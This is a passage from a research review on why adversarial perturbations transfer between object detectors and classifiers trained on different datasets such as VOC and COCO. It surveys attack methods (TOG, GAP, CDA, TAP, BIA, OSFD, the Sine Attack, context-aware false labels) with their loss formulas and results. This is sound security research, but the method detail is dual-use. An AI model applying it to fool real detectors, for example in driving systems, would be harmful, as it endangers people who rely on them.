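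| Fabrication | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Mislabelling, second most probable category | 4.58 | 7.02 |
| Mislabelling, least probable category | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Universal | 14.16 | 12.73 |

All of these attacks used the victim's weights. Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need the detector when adding the finished pattern to an image. However, they learned each pattern on the detector they then attacked, so the attack is white-box under the definition used for the other experiments. The table shows that TOG works on both benchmarks, but it doesn't measure transfer between them.

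Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, used TOG to test the effect of shared data directly. According to *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), they attacked detectors trained on disjoint datasets, and their results suggest that attacks transfer better when the two models' training data overlap more. The shared-data view predicts this correlation, but the correlation could have other causes, and its direction alone doesn't show how much damage an attack would do with no overlap.

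### Three maritime datasets

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment with TOG in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, using three collections of ship photographs. ABOships-PLUS consists mostly of small and medium-sized objects filmed from a sightseeing boat, SeaShips consists mostly of large ships, and SMD-Plus, from Singapore, has a more even mix of sizes. They merged all the labels into one, "maritime object", to make the categories comparable.

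Three datasets give seven possible training sets: each alone, each pair and all three together. Manasut and colleagues trained six YOLO models on each, starting from weights pretrained on COCO, which gave 42 detectors. They used every detector to attack every other and itself, 1,764 attacks in all, with the fabrication version of TOG and the same budget as Chow and colleagues. The attacked images always came from the victim's own validation set. Surrogate and victim had no training data in common in 432 of the attacks and some in common in the other 1,332. (Parts of the paper swap these two counts.)

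The average drop in mAP was small, about 10%. The table shows how it varied for surrogates trained on a single dataset. The last column is calculated from the other two, given that four of the seven possible victim training sets contain the surrogate's data.

| Surrogate trained on | All victims | Victims with no shared data | Victims with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
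| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

Shared data seems to make a very large difference for surrogates trained on ABOships-PLUS and none for those trained on SeaShips. This is probably because victims trained on ABOships-PLUS were easier to damage, whatever the surrogate. Manasut and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small objects and to ships that blend into the background. ABOships-PLUS surrogates were tested on these victims only in cases with shared data, whereas SeaShips surrogates were often tested on them in cases without it.

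Averaging the three rows mostly removes this problem, because each dataset then counts equally among the victims with and without shared data. The average drop in mAP is 12.5% with shared data and 5.3% without. The first figure includes 18 white-box attacks, where a model attacked itself. Even if all 18 had reduced mAP to zero, the remaining attacks would average 8.7%. So shared data appears to help transfer, but it is unclear by how much.

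Manasut and colleagues also tested whether surrogates trained on more data attack better regardless of overlap. Surrogates trained on all three datasets caused an average drop of 11.2%, compared with 9.4% for those trained on one, but the surrogates trained on all three share data with every victim. Among attacks with no shared data, surrogates trained on two datasets did not do significantly better than those trained on one (p = 0.22). This suggests that extra data helped mainly by increasing overlap, although the result does not rule out a separate benefit. The choice of YOLO model for the surrogate made a significant difference only when the surrogate's and victim's training data overlapped.

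### Separating shared images from other similarities

The main objection to all this evidence is that two detectors that share much of their training data usually also have similar accuracy, recognise the same categories and rely on similar features. Any of these similarities could make an attack transfer, and a correlation between training-data overlap and transfer cannot show which one did.

Differences in categories can't explain the maritime study's results, because every detector has only one category. Differences in features still could, because the three datasets differ in object size, backgrounds and cameras as well as in their photographs. The DAG models trained on VOC 2007 and on the 2012 validation images are better evidence. They had the same categories and backbone, similar clean scores and no photographs in common, so the drops of 55% and 48% show what an attack can do when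 only the shared photographs are missing. Shared pretraining could explain part of the remaining transfer.

The cleanest separation of shared images from shared categories comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the two independently. Each model learned half of a dataset's categories, and both models always had the same architecture and number of training images. Within the categories both models learned, they shared anywhere from none to all of their training images. The researchers repeated each combination five times and measured how many points of accuracy the victim model lost.

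The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and attack success. A value of 1 would mean that success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative value means that success tends to fall as overlap rises.

| Dataset | Categories in full dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
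| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with a hundred categories, the number of shared images predicts attack success well even though the amount of training data stays the same, which is good evidence that overlap has an effect of its own. On CIFAR-10, however, attacks tended to do worse with more shared images, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. Correlations also don't measure the size of an effect, so shared images could have a correlation of 0.82 with success and still add only a few points of damage.

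Richards and colleagues then changed the attack so that it could not depend on particular categories. At each step, they averaged the perturbations computed with 100 different random selections of the surrogate's outputs hidden. With this change, the number of shared categories hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose consistently with the proportion of shared images. An attacker with a COCO surrogate might use a similar method to rely less on the sixty categories that VOC lacks, but these experiments didn't include detectors.

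How much overlap in training data matters also depends on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all of them. This let them compare pairs of models that shared training data with pairs that did not, while holding both models' backbones and pretraining fixed.

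They attacked every model with AutoAttack, which runs several standard attacks in turn, and with CW-EOT, which looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8. Shared training data raised the success rate by 3 percentage points with AutoAttack and by 19 with CW-EOT, so testing with AutoAttack alone would have suggested that shared data barely matters.

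The objection about backbones and pretraining does not apply to these comparisons, but the one about features does, because models with different training data had also learned to recognise different types of fake. There were also exceptions to the general pattern. The training set with all the manipulations contained every face-editing image, yet CW-EOT attacks transferred between models trained on it and models trained on face editing alone only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with 24% to 34% for the other three types of manipulation. Mamede and colleagues conclude that overlap alone does not determine transfer.

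Chance variation between training runs can also produce small differences in transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports noticeable differences in transfer between two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Mamede and colleagues trained each of their models once, and Xie and colleagues report one copy of each detector. The 2007 ZFNet surrogate caused a drop of 64% in a victim that shared some of its photographs and 55% in one that shared none. Chance variation could explain part of that gap.

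## The case that networks share the features under attack

Xie and colleagues found that DAG perturbations kept more than half of their effect when transferred between VOC detectors trained on entirely different photographs. This could be because vision networks rely on similar features whatever photographs they learn from. If so, a perturbation that damages those features would harm both VOC and COCO detectors.

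Networks could share features for two reasons. Networks trained separately may learn similar features because recognizing edges, fur and wheels is useful in any large collection of photographs. Detectors may also start from the same pretrained backbone and keep most of its features. In both cases, an attack should lose little effectiveness when moved from a VOC detector to a COCO detector. An attack should also transfer better if it targets a network's internal features instead of its final outputs, and the attacker shouldn't need photographs like the victim's, or even a detector, to create it.

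### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, the same kind of fragile pattern as in the wearable-sensor study. It reports that these patterns are widespread in standard datasets and that people can't make sense of them.

This account fits the shared-data view if the fragile patterns are quirks of one training set, such as the texture of the grass under its cows. But some of these patterns are probably common to photographs in general. If a faint texture in fur predicts "cat" in VOC, it probably does so in COCO too, and detectors trained on either dataset could learn to use it. The account explains why an attack might transfer, but not whether the two models need to be trained on the same photographs.

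*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) goes further, arguing that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. A perturbation that turns a dog into a cat might then contain faint traces of the patterns that more robust networks use to recognise cats. The paper also uses this finding to build targeted attacks that transfer well. If the paper is right, transfer between datasets is less surprising, because any network that recognises cats needs some of these patterns.

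### Four generator attacks

Much of the evidence for shared features comes from four attacks that train a perturbation generator in much the same way. The attacker gives the generator an image, clips the output so that no pixel changes by more than the budget, and feeds the result to a surrogate classifier with fixed weights. The attacker then updates the generator using the gradient of a loss. The attacks differ mainly in the loss they use.

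*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced GAP, the earliest of the four. Its loss uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to a chosen category. A probability of 0.9 for "dog" gives a cross-entropy of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes two versions of the loss, one that trains the generator to raise the cross-entropy for the correct category and one that trains it to lower the cross-entropy for the category the classifier rated least likely.

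GAP's loss ignores how the classifier scored the clean picture. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, changed this in an attack called CDA. They subtract each category's clean score from its attacked score before computing the cross-entropy:

loss = −log [ exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) ÷ Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ]

Here aₖ is the classifier's score for category k on the clean image, a′ₖ is its score on the perturbed one, and y is the correct category. The generator is trained to maximize this loss, which Naseer and colleagues call relativistic cross-entropy.

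The subtraction helps because it gives the generator a large gradient even when the classifier is confidently correct. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the correct category's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the classifier gives to that category. When p is 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, so the picture contributes little to the generator's training. With the relativistic version, a perturbation that leaves the scores unchanged makes every difference zero. Each of 1,000 categories then gets a probability of 0.001, and the gradient is −0.999. In a test with a generator trained on paintings, the new loss raised the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changed, by 7 to 9 percentage points on four victims.

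GAP and CDA both work through the surrogate's categories. TAP, the attack of Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, works on the features at one middle layer instead. With f(x) for the features of the clean picture and f(x′) for those of the perturbed one, the generator maximises the squared distance between them:

loss = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Nakka and Salzmann chose to attack the middle layers after visualising the filters of several classifiers. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, and filters near the output responded to objects. The filters in between responded to textures that looked similar across networks. Disrupting the early layers took larger perturbations. Attacks on the last layers worked well on the surrogate but transferred poorly.

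*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIA, which also targets a middle layer but minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of features have the same proportions, whatever their overall scale. Halving every feature would therefore raise TAP's loss but leave BIA's unchanged, so BIA has to change the proportions. One variant randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets.

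### Paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues trained CDA generators on paintings and comics and used them to perturb ImageNet photographs. With a VGG-16 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19 on 99.0% of photographs and ResNet-152 on 47.9%. A generator trained on ImageNet did only slightly better, with 99.4% and 52.6%. But the surrogate and the victims were all ImageNet classifiers, so only the generator's training images came from outside ImageNet.

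The results were much weaker when the surrogate was a classifier trained on chest X-rays. The comics generator then fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 32% to 48% of photographs, while random noise with the same size limit fooled them on 17% to 24%. The paper's headline success rate of about 99% therefore doesn't apply to an attacker without a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset.

Nakka and Salzmann compared three of the attacks in both situations. The table gives average fooling rates (%) on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10, leaving out white-box cases.

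| Surrogate trained on | Generator trained on | GAP | CDA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | Comics | 76.9 | 80.5 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet | Paintings | 72.9 | 76.8 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 41.2 | 40.6 | 62.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Comics | 60.9 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Paintings | 68.0 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | 37.1 | 34.5 | 60.4 |

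TAP did best in every row, as the shared-features view predicts for an attack on middle layers. Training on comics or paintings instead of ImageNet lowered no attack's fooling rate by more than a point. But training the generator on chest X-rays reduced TAP's fooling rate from 90.8% to 62.0%, a larger drop than training the surrogate on them caused.

The similarity of the data matters even for an attack designed around shared features, as Nakka and Salzmann acknowledge. They found that ImageNet photographs and paintings strongly activate many of the same channels in a middle layer, while X-rays share fewer of those channels with ImageNet. VOC and COCO both draw on Flickr, so they should be far closer to each other than ImageNet is to X-rays.

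Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BIA on ImageNet and used it to attack classifiers trained on other datasets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it fell only from 96.0% to 90.4%.

That result is easy to explain, because house numbers look little like ImageNet's photographs. The STL-10 result is harder to explain, because STL-10 contains animals and vehicles, much like ImageNet, yet accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 69.5%. Similar content is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer well.

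### From classifiers to detectors

Nakka and Salzmann also used their generators against four SSD detectors trained on VOC, each with a different backbone. The surrogates were ImageNet classifiers and the perturbation budget was 16. The detectors averaged 62.7% mAP on clean images. Generators trained on ImageNet reduced this to 14.5% with GAP, 14.4% with CDA and 9.3% with TAP. Generators trained on comics reduced it to 22.2%, 21.1% and 10.0%, respectively.

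TAP removed 84% of the detectors' mAP without using a detector, a VOC photograph or a VOC label. Replacing ImageNet with comics weakened GAP and CDA by about 7 points of mAP and TAP by less than 1. This is good evidence that classifiers and detectors share features an attacker can exploit, though a perturbation budget of 16 is fairly large.

*Adversarial Attack across Datasets* describes a much simpler pattern that also carries over from classifiers to detectors. Its surrogates were three small ResNet-18 classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and two on separate subsets of ImageNet, all on pictures 32 to 84 pixels wide. Qin, Xiong and colleagues first built Image Classification Eraser (ICE), an attack that makes a specially trained network as uncertain as possible about a picture. ICE produced similar textures for very different pictures, and each texture consisted mainly of three sine waves,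 one per colour channel.

They then optimised the waves directly, in what they call the Sine Attack. Each wave is defined by its frequency, direction and starting point, so nine numbers describe the whole perturbation. The attacker adds the full budget of 15 to a pixel value where the wave is positive and subtracts 15 where it is negative, which covers the picture with regular stripes.

The victim models were COCO detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. The Sine Attack nearly halved the mAP of both RetinaNet, from 36.6% to 19.3%, and Mask R-CNN, from 38.0% to 20.3%. CDA reduced Mask R-CNN's mAP to 25.9%, and ICE reduced it to 28.8%. A single gradient step on the surrogates had much less effect, reducing Mask R-CNN's mAP only to 35.7% and Faster R-CNN's from 37.4% to 34.7%.

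The single-step attack also changed pixels by the full 15, so the size of the change can't explain the Sine Attack's success. The scale of the patterns might explain part of it. The attacker computed the single-step perturbation on shrunken copies of each photograph and then enlarged it, which made its details coarser, but it could draw the waves at full size. The test also doesn't rule out shared training data, because two of the three surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the detectors' backbones probably were too.

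Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, used GAP's method to make universal perturbations with a budget of 20, using three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19 and DenseNet-169) as surrogates. The best perturbation reduced YOLOv3's score on COCO from 40.9% to 10.0%, a relative drop of 76%, and Faster R-CNN's score on VOC from 69.5% to 24.1%, a relative drop of 65%. However, both the detectors and the datasets differ between these results, and the study did not swap VOC and COCO.

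The patterns were smaller than the photographs, so the attacker either stretched or tiled them. Tiling worked best on both detectors. It keeps the texture at its original scale, which should matter if the attack works by triggering filters that respond to textures of a particular size.

Some of the study's other results cast doubt on whether the damage came from features the surrogates had learned. With a different generator design, a recursive U-Net, the scores were the same to one decimal place whether the generator trained on 10 ImageNet categories or 1,000. They were also nearly the same for all three surrogates. Training apparently did little to shape the pattern, yet the pattern still lowered YOLOv3's score by up to 19.3 points and Faster R-CNN's by up to 34.7, well over half the drop from the best perturbation. At a perturbation budget of 20, many strong regular patterns may do considerable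 damage whether or not an attacker has tuned them to a surrogate.

### The region proposal stage

A more specific claim is that detectors share a weak point in how they propose objects. *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) calls Faster R-CNN's region proposal network a "common bottleneck". This network scores and adjusts anchor boxes in one pass, as SSD and YOLO do, so an attack on it might harm all three kinds of detector.

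TransRPN computes a separate perturbation for each image. The attacker records the proposal network's features at three layers, then takes up to 20 small steps to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features, with a perturbation budget of 15. Li and colleagues compared this feature loss with two losses that target the network's output. The confidence loss lowers the scores of correct proposals, and the shape loss pushes their boxes out of place.

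The table gives mAP (%) at an overlap threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 COCO images. All the attacks used a proposal network with a VGG-16 backbone.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Random noise | 55 | 39 | 41 | 38 |
| Confidence loss | 36 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Shape loss | 22 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
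| Feature loss | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Perturbations made with the feature loss transferred far better than those made with the other losses, even to detectors with a different backbone and no separate proposal stage. Random noise had little effect, so image degradation alone doesn't explain the result.

However, these results are better evidence for shared features than for the claim about region proposals. If the proposal stage were the weak point, attacks on its output should transfer well, but they did not. The three attacked layers also belong to the VGG-16 backbone, which extracts features before the network proposes any regions. Attacking the same layers in a detector without a proposal network might work just as well.

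Li and colleagues also tested TransRPN on VOC, where it reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 70% to 4% and SSD's from 68% to 26%. Both detectors had VGG-16 backbones and were trained on the combined 2007 and 2012 images. It is unclear whether the attack's proposal network was trained on VOC or COCO, so the result can't count as evidence of transfer between the two datasets.

### Do detectors use different features?

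Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* that detector features are "fundamentally different" from classifier features. A classifier can use the whole picture to choose a category, while a detector has to locate each object and so depends more on small regions. A detector's features are strongest where the objects are. Ding and colleagues argue that feature attacks designed for classifiers work poorly on detectors because they ignore these differences.

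Their own attack, OSFD, also targets backbone features. It maximises the squared difference between the perturbed features and three times the clean ones. If a feature's clean value on an object is 10, the perturbed value starts near 10 and is compared with 30, so the attacker increases the difference by pushing the feature down.

Just outside the object, the clean feature may be 0. The attacker randomly rotates and resizes the perturbed picture at each step, which can move part of the object's response into this area and produce a value such as 4. Raising that value increases its difference from the clean feature. The attack therefore weakens the detector's response to the object and strengthens the response around it, which hides the original box and often creates false ones nearby.

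Ding and colleagues compared OSFD with two feature attacks designed for classifiers, NRDM and FDA, and with TOG, which uses the detector's final output. NRDM maximises the distance between clean and perturbed features, much as TAP does. The comparison used 2,000 VOC photographs and a perturbation budget of only 5. All eight detectors were trained on COCO, so the experiment tests the attacks on new images, not across detectors trained on different datasets. The table gives the seven victims' average mAP (%) for each surrogate, using COCO's stricter scoring.

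| Surrogate | Clean | NRDM | FDA | TOG | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 63.6 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| VFNet | 61.6 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 21.5 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 61.7 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 |

OSFD did best with every surrogate, so designing an attack around detectors helps. But NRDM still removed 57% to 80% of the victims' mAP, and it matched or beat TOG with three of the four surrogates. FDA's weak result with Mask R-CNN is the clearest case of a classifier attack failing.

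OSFD's advantage also depends heavily on the random changes to the picture. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and no rotation, resizing or blurring, OSFD left the victims with 19.5% mAP. NRDM, which still used random resizing and padding, was the stronger attack and left them with 14.7%.

The experiment tests classifier methods on detector surrogates, so it doesn't show whether a classifier's own features are useful for attacking a detector. Li and colleagues give some evidence by comparing TransRPN with dispersion reduction, an attack that flattens the features of an ImageNet classifier, on COCO images resized to 224 pixels. Dispersion reduction lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 18% to 6%, close to TransRPN's 3%. On Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, it lowered mAP only from 28% to 17%, while TransRPN lowered it to 2%.

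The comparison suggests that a detector is sometimes a much better surrogate than a classifier, although the attacks also differ in other ways. However, TAP's results on SSD would be hard to explain if classifiers and detectors had fundamentally different features. More plausibly, they share many low- and mid-level features, but detectors use them more locally, which OSFD can exploit.

### Shared pretraining

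Ding and colleagues' results are consistent with detectors inheriting these shared features from ImageNet pretraining. When the surrogate was VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, OSFD reduced three victims with the same backbone to 0.5% mAP or less. One of them was DETR, which has a very different design after the backbone. Victims with Darknet, Swin or CSPDarknet backbones still scored between 6.5% and 11.9% mAP. Every detector had trained on COCO, so differences in detection data can't explain the gap.

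The victim detectors that did worst shared the source detector's backbone architecture and probably its starting weights, and either could be responsible. To separate the two, one would have to train the same backbone from scratch for one detector and from ImageNet weights for another. TransRPN also transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet and MobileNet backbones, which can't have inherited VGG-16's weights but may have learned similar features from the same ImageNet photographs. If so, shared pretraining is partly a form of shared training data, even when the detection datasets have no photographs in common.

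One test in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* comes closer to removing ImageNet's influence. The attacker learned the Sine Attack from CIFAR-10 alone and used it on three classifiers trained on CUB, a dataset of bird species. It fooled them on 50%, 93% and 95% of the pictures they had classified correctly. The classifiers were only 48% to 55% accurate on clean pictures, which suggests that they hadn't started from ImageNet weights, but also that they were unusually easy to fool. The attack's budget of 15 also allowed large perturbations.

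## The case that labels and scene context decide transfer

Some attackers want a detector to make a particular mistake, such as reporting a sofa where there is a television. Damage to shared features can explain why a detector makes a mistake, but not which one. On a third view of transfer, success depends on the victim's categories and the scenes it was trained on. Detectors learn which objects appear together, where and at what size. A false sofa should therefore transfer more easily if the other reported objects belong in a living room, and it should fail to transfer if the victim has no sofa category or learned from sofas in very different surroundings.

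If labels and scene context decide transfer, attacks between VOC and COCO should lose the most effectiveness when their false labels come from the sixty categories that only COCO has. They should lose little when both datasets have the labels and show those objects in similar scenes.

### How much detectors rely on context

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how strongly each pair of COCO categories goes together, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

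NPMI = log [ p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j)) ] ÷ −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of images containing category i, and p(i, j) is the share containing both categories. Suppose 10% of images contain a chair, 10% contain a table and 5% contain both. By chance, the two would appear together in 1% of images, so the ratio is 5 and the NPMI is 0.54. A pair scores 0 if it appears together only as often as expected by chance. In COCO, toasters and microwaves score high, toasters and cars score low, and toasters and giraffes never appear together in the training images.

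The researchers then compared detectors' scores on objects with typical and atypical companions. Co-DINO, a transformer detector, scored 9.5 mAP points lower on objects with atypical companions when it had a ResNet-50 backbone, and 5.4 points lower with a larger backbone. Grounding DINO, which takes category names as text, scored 6.3 points lower.

Current detectors clearly use context, but most of their accuracy doesn't depend on it. When Gairola and colleagues trained the smaller Co-DINO with standard methods, it scored 53.2 on objects in typical combinations and 44.0 on objects in atypical ones. On artificial images, it scored 88.2 for typical scenes and 83.3 for objects that never appear together in COCO's training set.

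### Choosing false labels that fit together

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) built an attack from statistics of this kind in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. They took the statistics from the VOC 2007 training and validation images to attack VOC pictures, and from the COCO 2017 training images to attack COCO pictures.

For each category, they counted how often every category appeared alongside it and divided each count by the total. In one of their examples, 46% of the objects that appear with a table are chairs. They also recorded the distance between the centres of each pair of objects, and the height and width of one object when the other is present. They divided these measurements by the image's diagonal to make images of different sizes comparable.

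The attacker picks one object and a false label that doesn't occur in the picture. Other objects become helpers, with false labels sampled from that label's row of the co-occurrence table. If the attacker wants a television to be detected as a sofa, a helper's false label is likely to be chair or potted plant. If there are too few objects, the attacker adds phantom ones, and only these are placed and sized using the average distance and size for the pair of categories.

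The attacker computes the perturbation with TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, using the list of false labels as the target. The first attempt uses no helpers. If the victim doesn't output the false label, the attacker adds a helper and tries again, up to a maximum of five. This takes a few queries to the victim, but the attacker uses the outputs only to decide when to stop.

Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates and tested six other detectors as victims. They attacked 500 VOC images and 500 COCO images, each with two to six objects. An attack succeeded if the victim reported the false label in a box that overlapped the chosen object by more than 0.3. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the six victims, calculated from the published results.

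| Images | Budget | No helpers | Helpers with random labels | Helpers chosen by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| VOC | 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| VOC | 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| COCO | 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| COCO | 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO | 30 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20 points is relative to the attack with no helpers. The largest gain was 20.8 points, against Deformable DETR on VOC images with a budget of 20. Random helpers alone gave 15.0 of those points, so most of the improvement did not depend on plausible scenes. Adding helpers also gives the attack more attempts, and a success on any attempt counts.

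The fairer comparison is between random and context-based helpers. The context-based ones did better in 34 of 36 combinations of victim, budget and image set, but on average they added only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

All the detectors were trained on COCO. For VOC images, Cai and colleagues ignored detections outside VOC's twenty categories. The VOC experiments therefore tested the attacks on new images, but not against detectors trained on VOC.

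Cai and colleagues compare the two datasets' co-occurrence tables for the twenty shared categories, find an average correlation of 0.90 between rows, and conclude that an attacker could use either table. This figure may overstate the similarity, because people appear with almost everything in both datasets, and one large value in the same position in both rows can produce a high correlation by itself. Still, it suggests that a false scene plausible in COCO will often be plausible in VOC too, if it uses shared categories.

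### Victims that check for context

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, the victim's defence flags an image as attacked if any two of the reported categories never appear together in the training data. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, so the whole set of false labels has to be right the first time.

The attacker first finds labels that appear alongside the desired false label in the training data, then chooses among them using a table of how often the attack turns one category into another on the surrogate. For example, a sofa might be easier to turn into a chair than into a bus.

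The surrogate was Faster R-CNN and the victims were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. On VOC images with a budget of 10, random labels succeeded 16% of the time on average, plausible labels 23%, and plausible labels chosen with the success table 26%. On COCO images, the figures were 14%, 17% and 19%.

These gains are weak evidence about transfer, because an attack counts as successful only if its output passes the context check. In one example, the attack with random labels turned three chairs into a dog, a bus and a bird, as planned, but still failed because the check flagged the combination. Even on the surrogate, where no transfer is needed, plausible labels raised success on VOC images from 30.4% to 65.2%. Context helps an attacker evade a context check, but most detectors don't have one.

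These models were also all trained on COCO. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the attacker and victim share a data distribution, labels and context, and suggests varying these in future work. So neither attack's results show whether a mismatch between VOC and COCO would stop it.

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later found that much simpler labels work just as well. It tested giving every object in the picture the same false label, which easily passes a co-occurrence check. On COCO images with a perturbation budget of 30, this fooled a black-box victim 21% to 38% of the time, depending on the label, compared with 18% to 34% for the method of Cai and colleagues. GLOW's own method, which copies labels from the training image with the most similar layout, scored 21% to 35%, but it produced more realistic layouts, which could matter against a stricter check.

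The choice of false label had a larger effect. Bao and colleagues ranked labels by how close their names were in meaning to those of the objects in the picture. On COCO images, attacks using the closest labels succeeded nearly twice as often as those using distant ones, whichever method chose the helpers' labels. This fits the view that labels matter, but objects with related names often look alike, so shared features could also explain the result.

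### When the victim lacks the label

Suppose an attacker uses a COCO-trained surrogate to try to make a VOC-trained victim misclassify a television. If the false label is "couch", the attack could succeed completely, because VOC has the same category under the name "sofa". Both datasets also include chairs and potted plants, which would be useful as helper objects.

If the false label is "refrigerator", the attack can't succeed in this sense, because the VOC detector has no such category. The perturbation might stop the detector from finding the television, or it might have no effect. VOC also lacks categories for microwaves and ovens, which would be natural helpers on COCO.

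An attacker with a COCO surrogate can avoid this problem by using only the twenty shared labels. An attacker with a VOC surrogate has a harder problem, because a COCO victim can report sixty categories that the surrogate never learned. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for cases like this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* and tested it on image classifiers.

The attacker feeds the victim clean pictures from each of the surrogate's categories and records the victim's predictions in a class correspondence matrix. To make the victim predict "truck", the attacker finds the surrogate category whose pictures the victim most often labels as trucks, which might be "bus" for a VOC surrogate. The attacker then perturbs the image toward "bus" on the surrogate. Building the matrix takes some queries, but the attacker needs to do it only once and can do it before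 attacking any image.

Inkawhich and colleagues tried two ways of pushing an image toward the proxy category. The output attack lowers the surrogate's cross-entropy for that category. The feature attack uses small networks that take the surrogate's features at several layers and estimate the probability that the image belongs to the proxy category. The attack raises that probability and moves the features away from those of the clean image.

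For their first test, they grouped ImageNet classes into thirty broad categories, then trained the surrogates on fifteen and the victims on the other fifteen, so the two groups of models shared no labels or training images. They used two surrogates together, six victims and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives average success rates (%) for six of the eleven pairs they tested. The last column counts any wrong answer from the victim, including the one the attack intended.

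| False label | Proxy | Output attack, intended label | Feature attack, intended label | Feature attack, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 | 69.8 |
| Beetle | Other insect | 8.1 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5 | 5.7 | 45.9 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 | 59.9 |

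A targeted attack can therefore work without a shared label, but it needs a good proxy. All eleven pairs corresponded strongly in the matrix, yet four had success rates below 25% even with the feature attack. In a harder test, where the two sets of categories had less in common, the best pair had a success rate of only 44.8%.

The feature attack's large lead also suggests that labels and features are compatible explanations of transfer. The matrix helps the attacker choose which features to imitate, but this works only if the victim relies on similar features.

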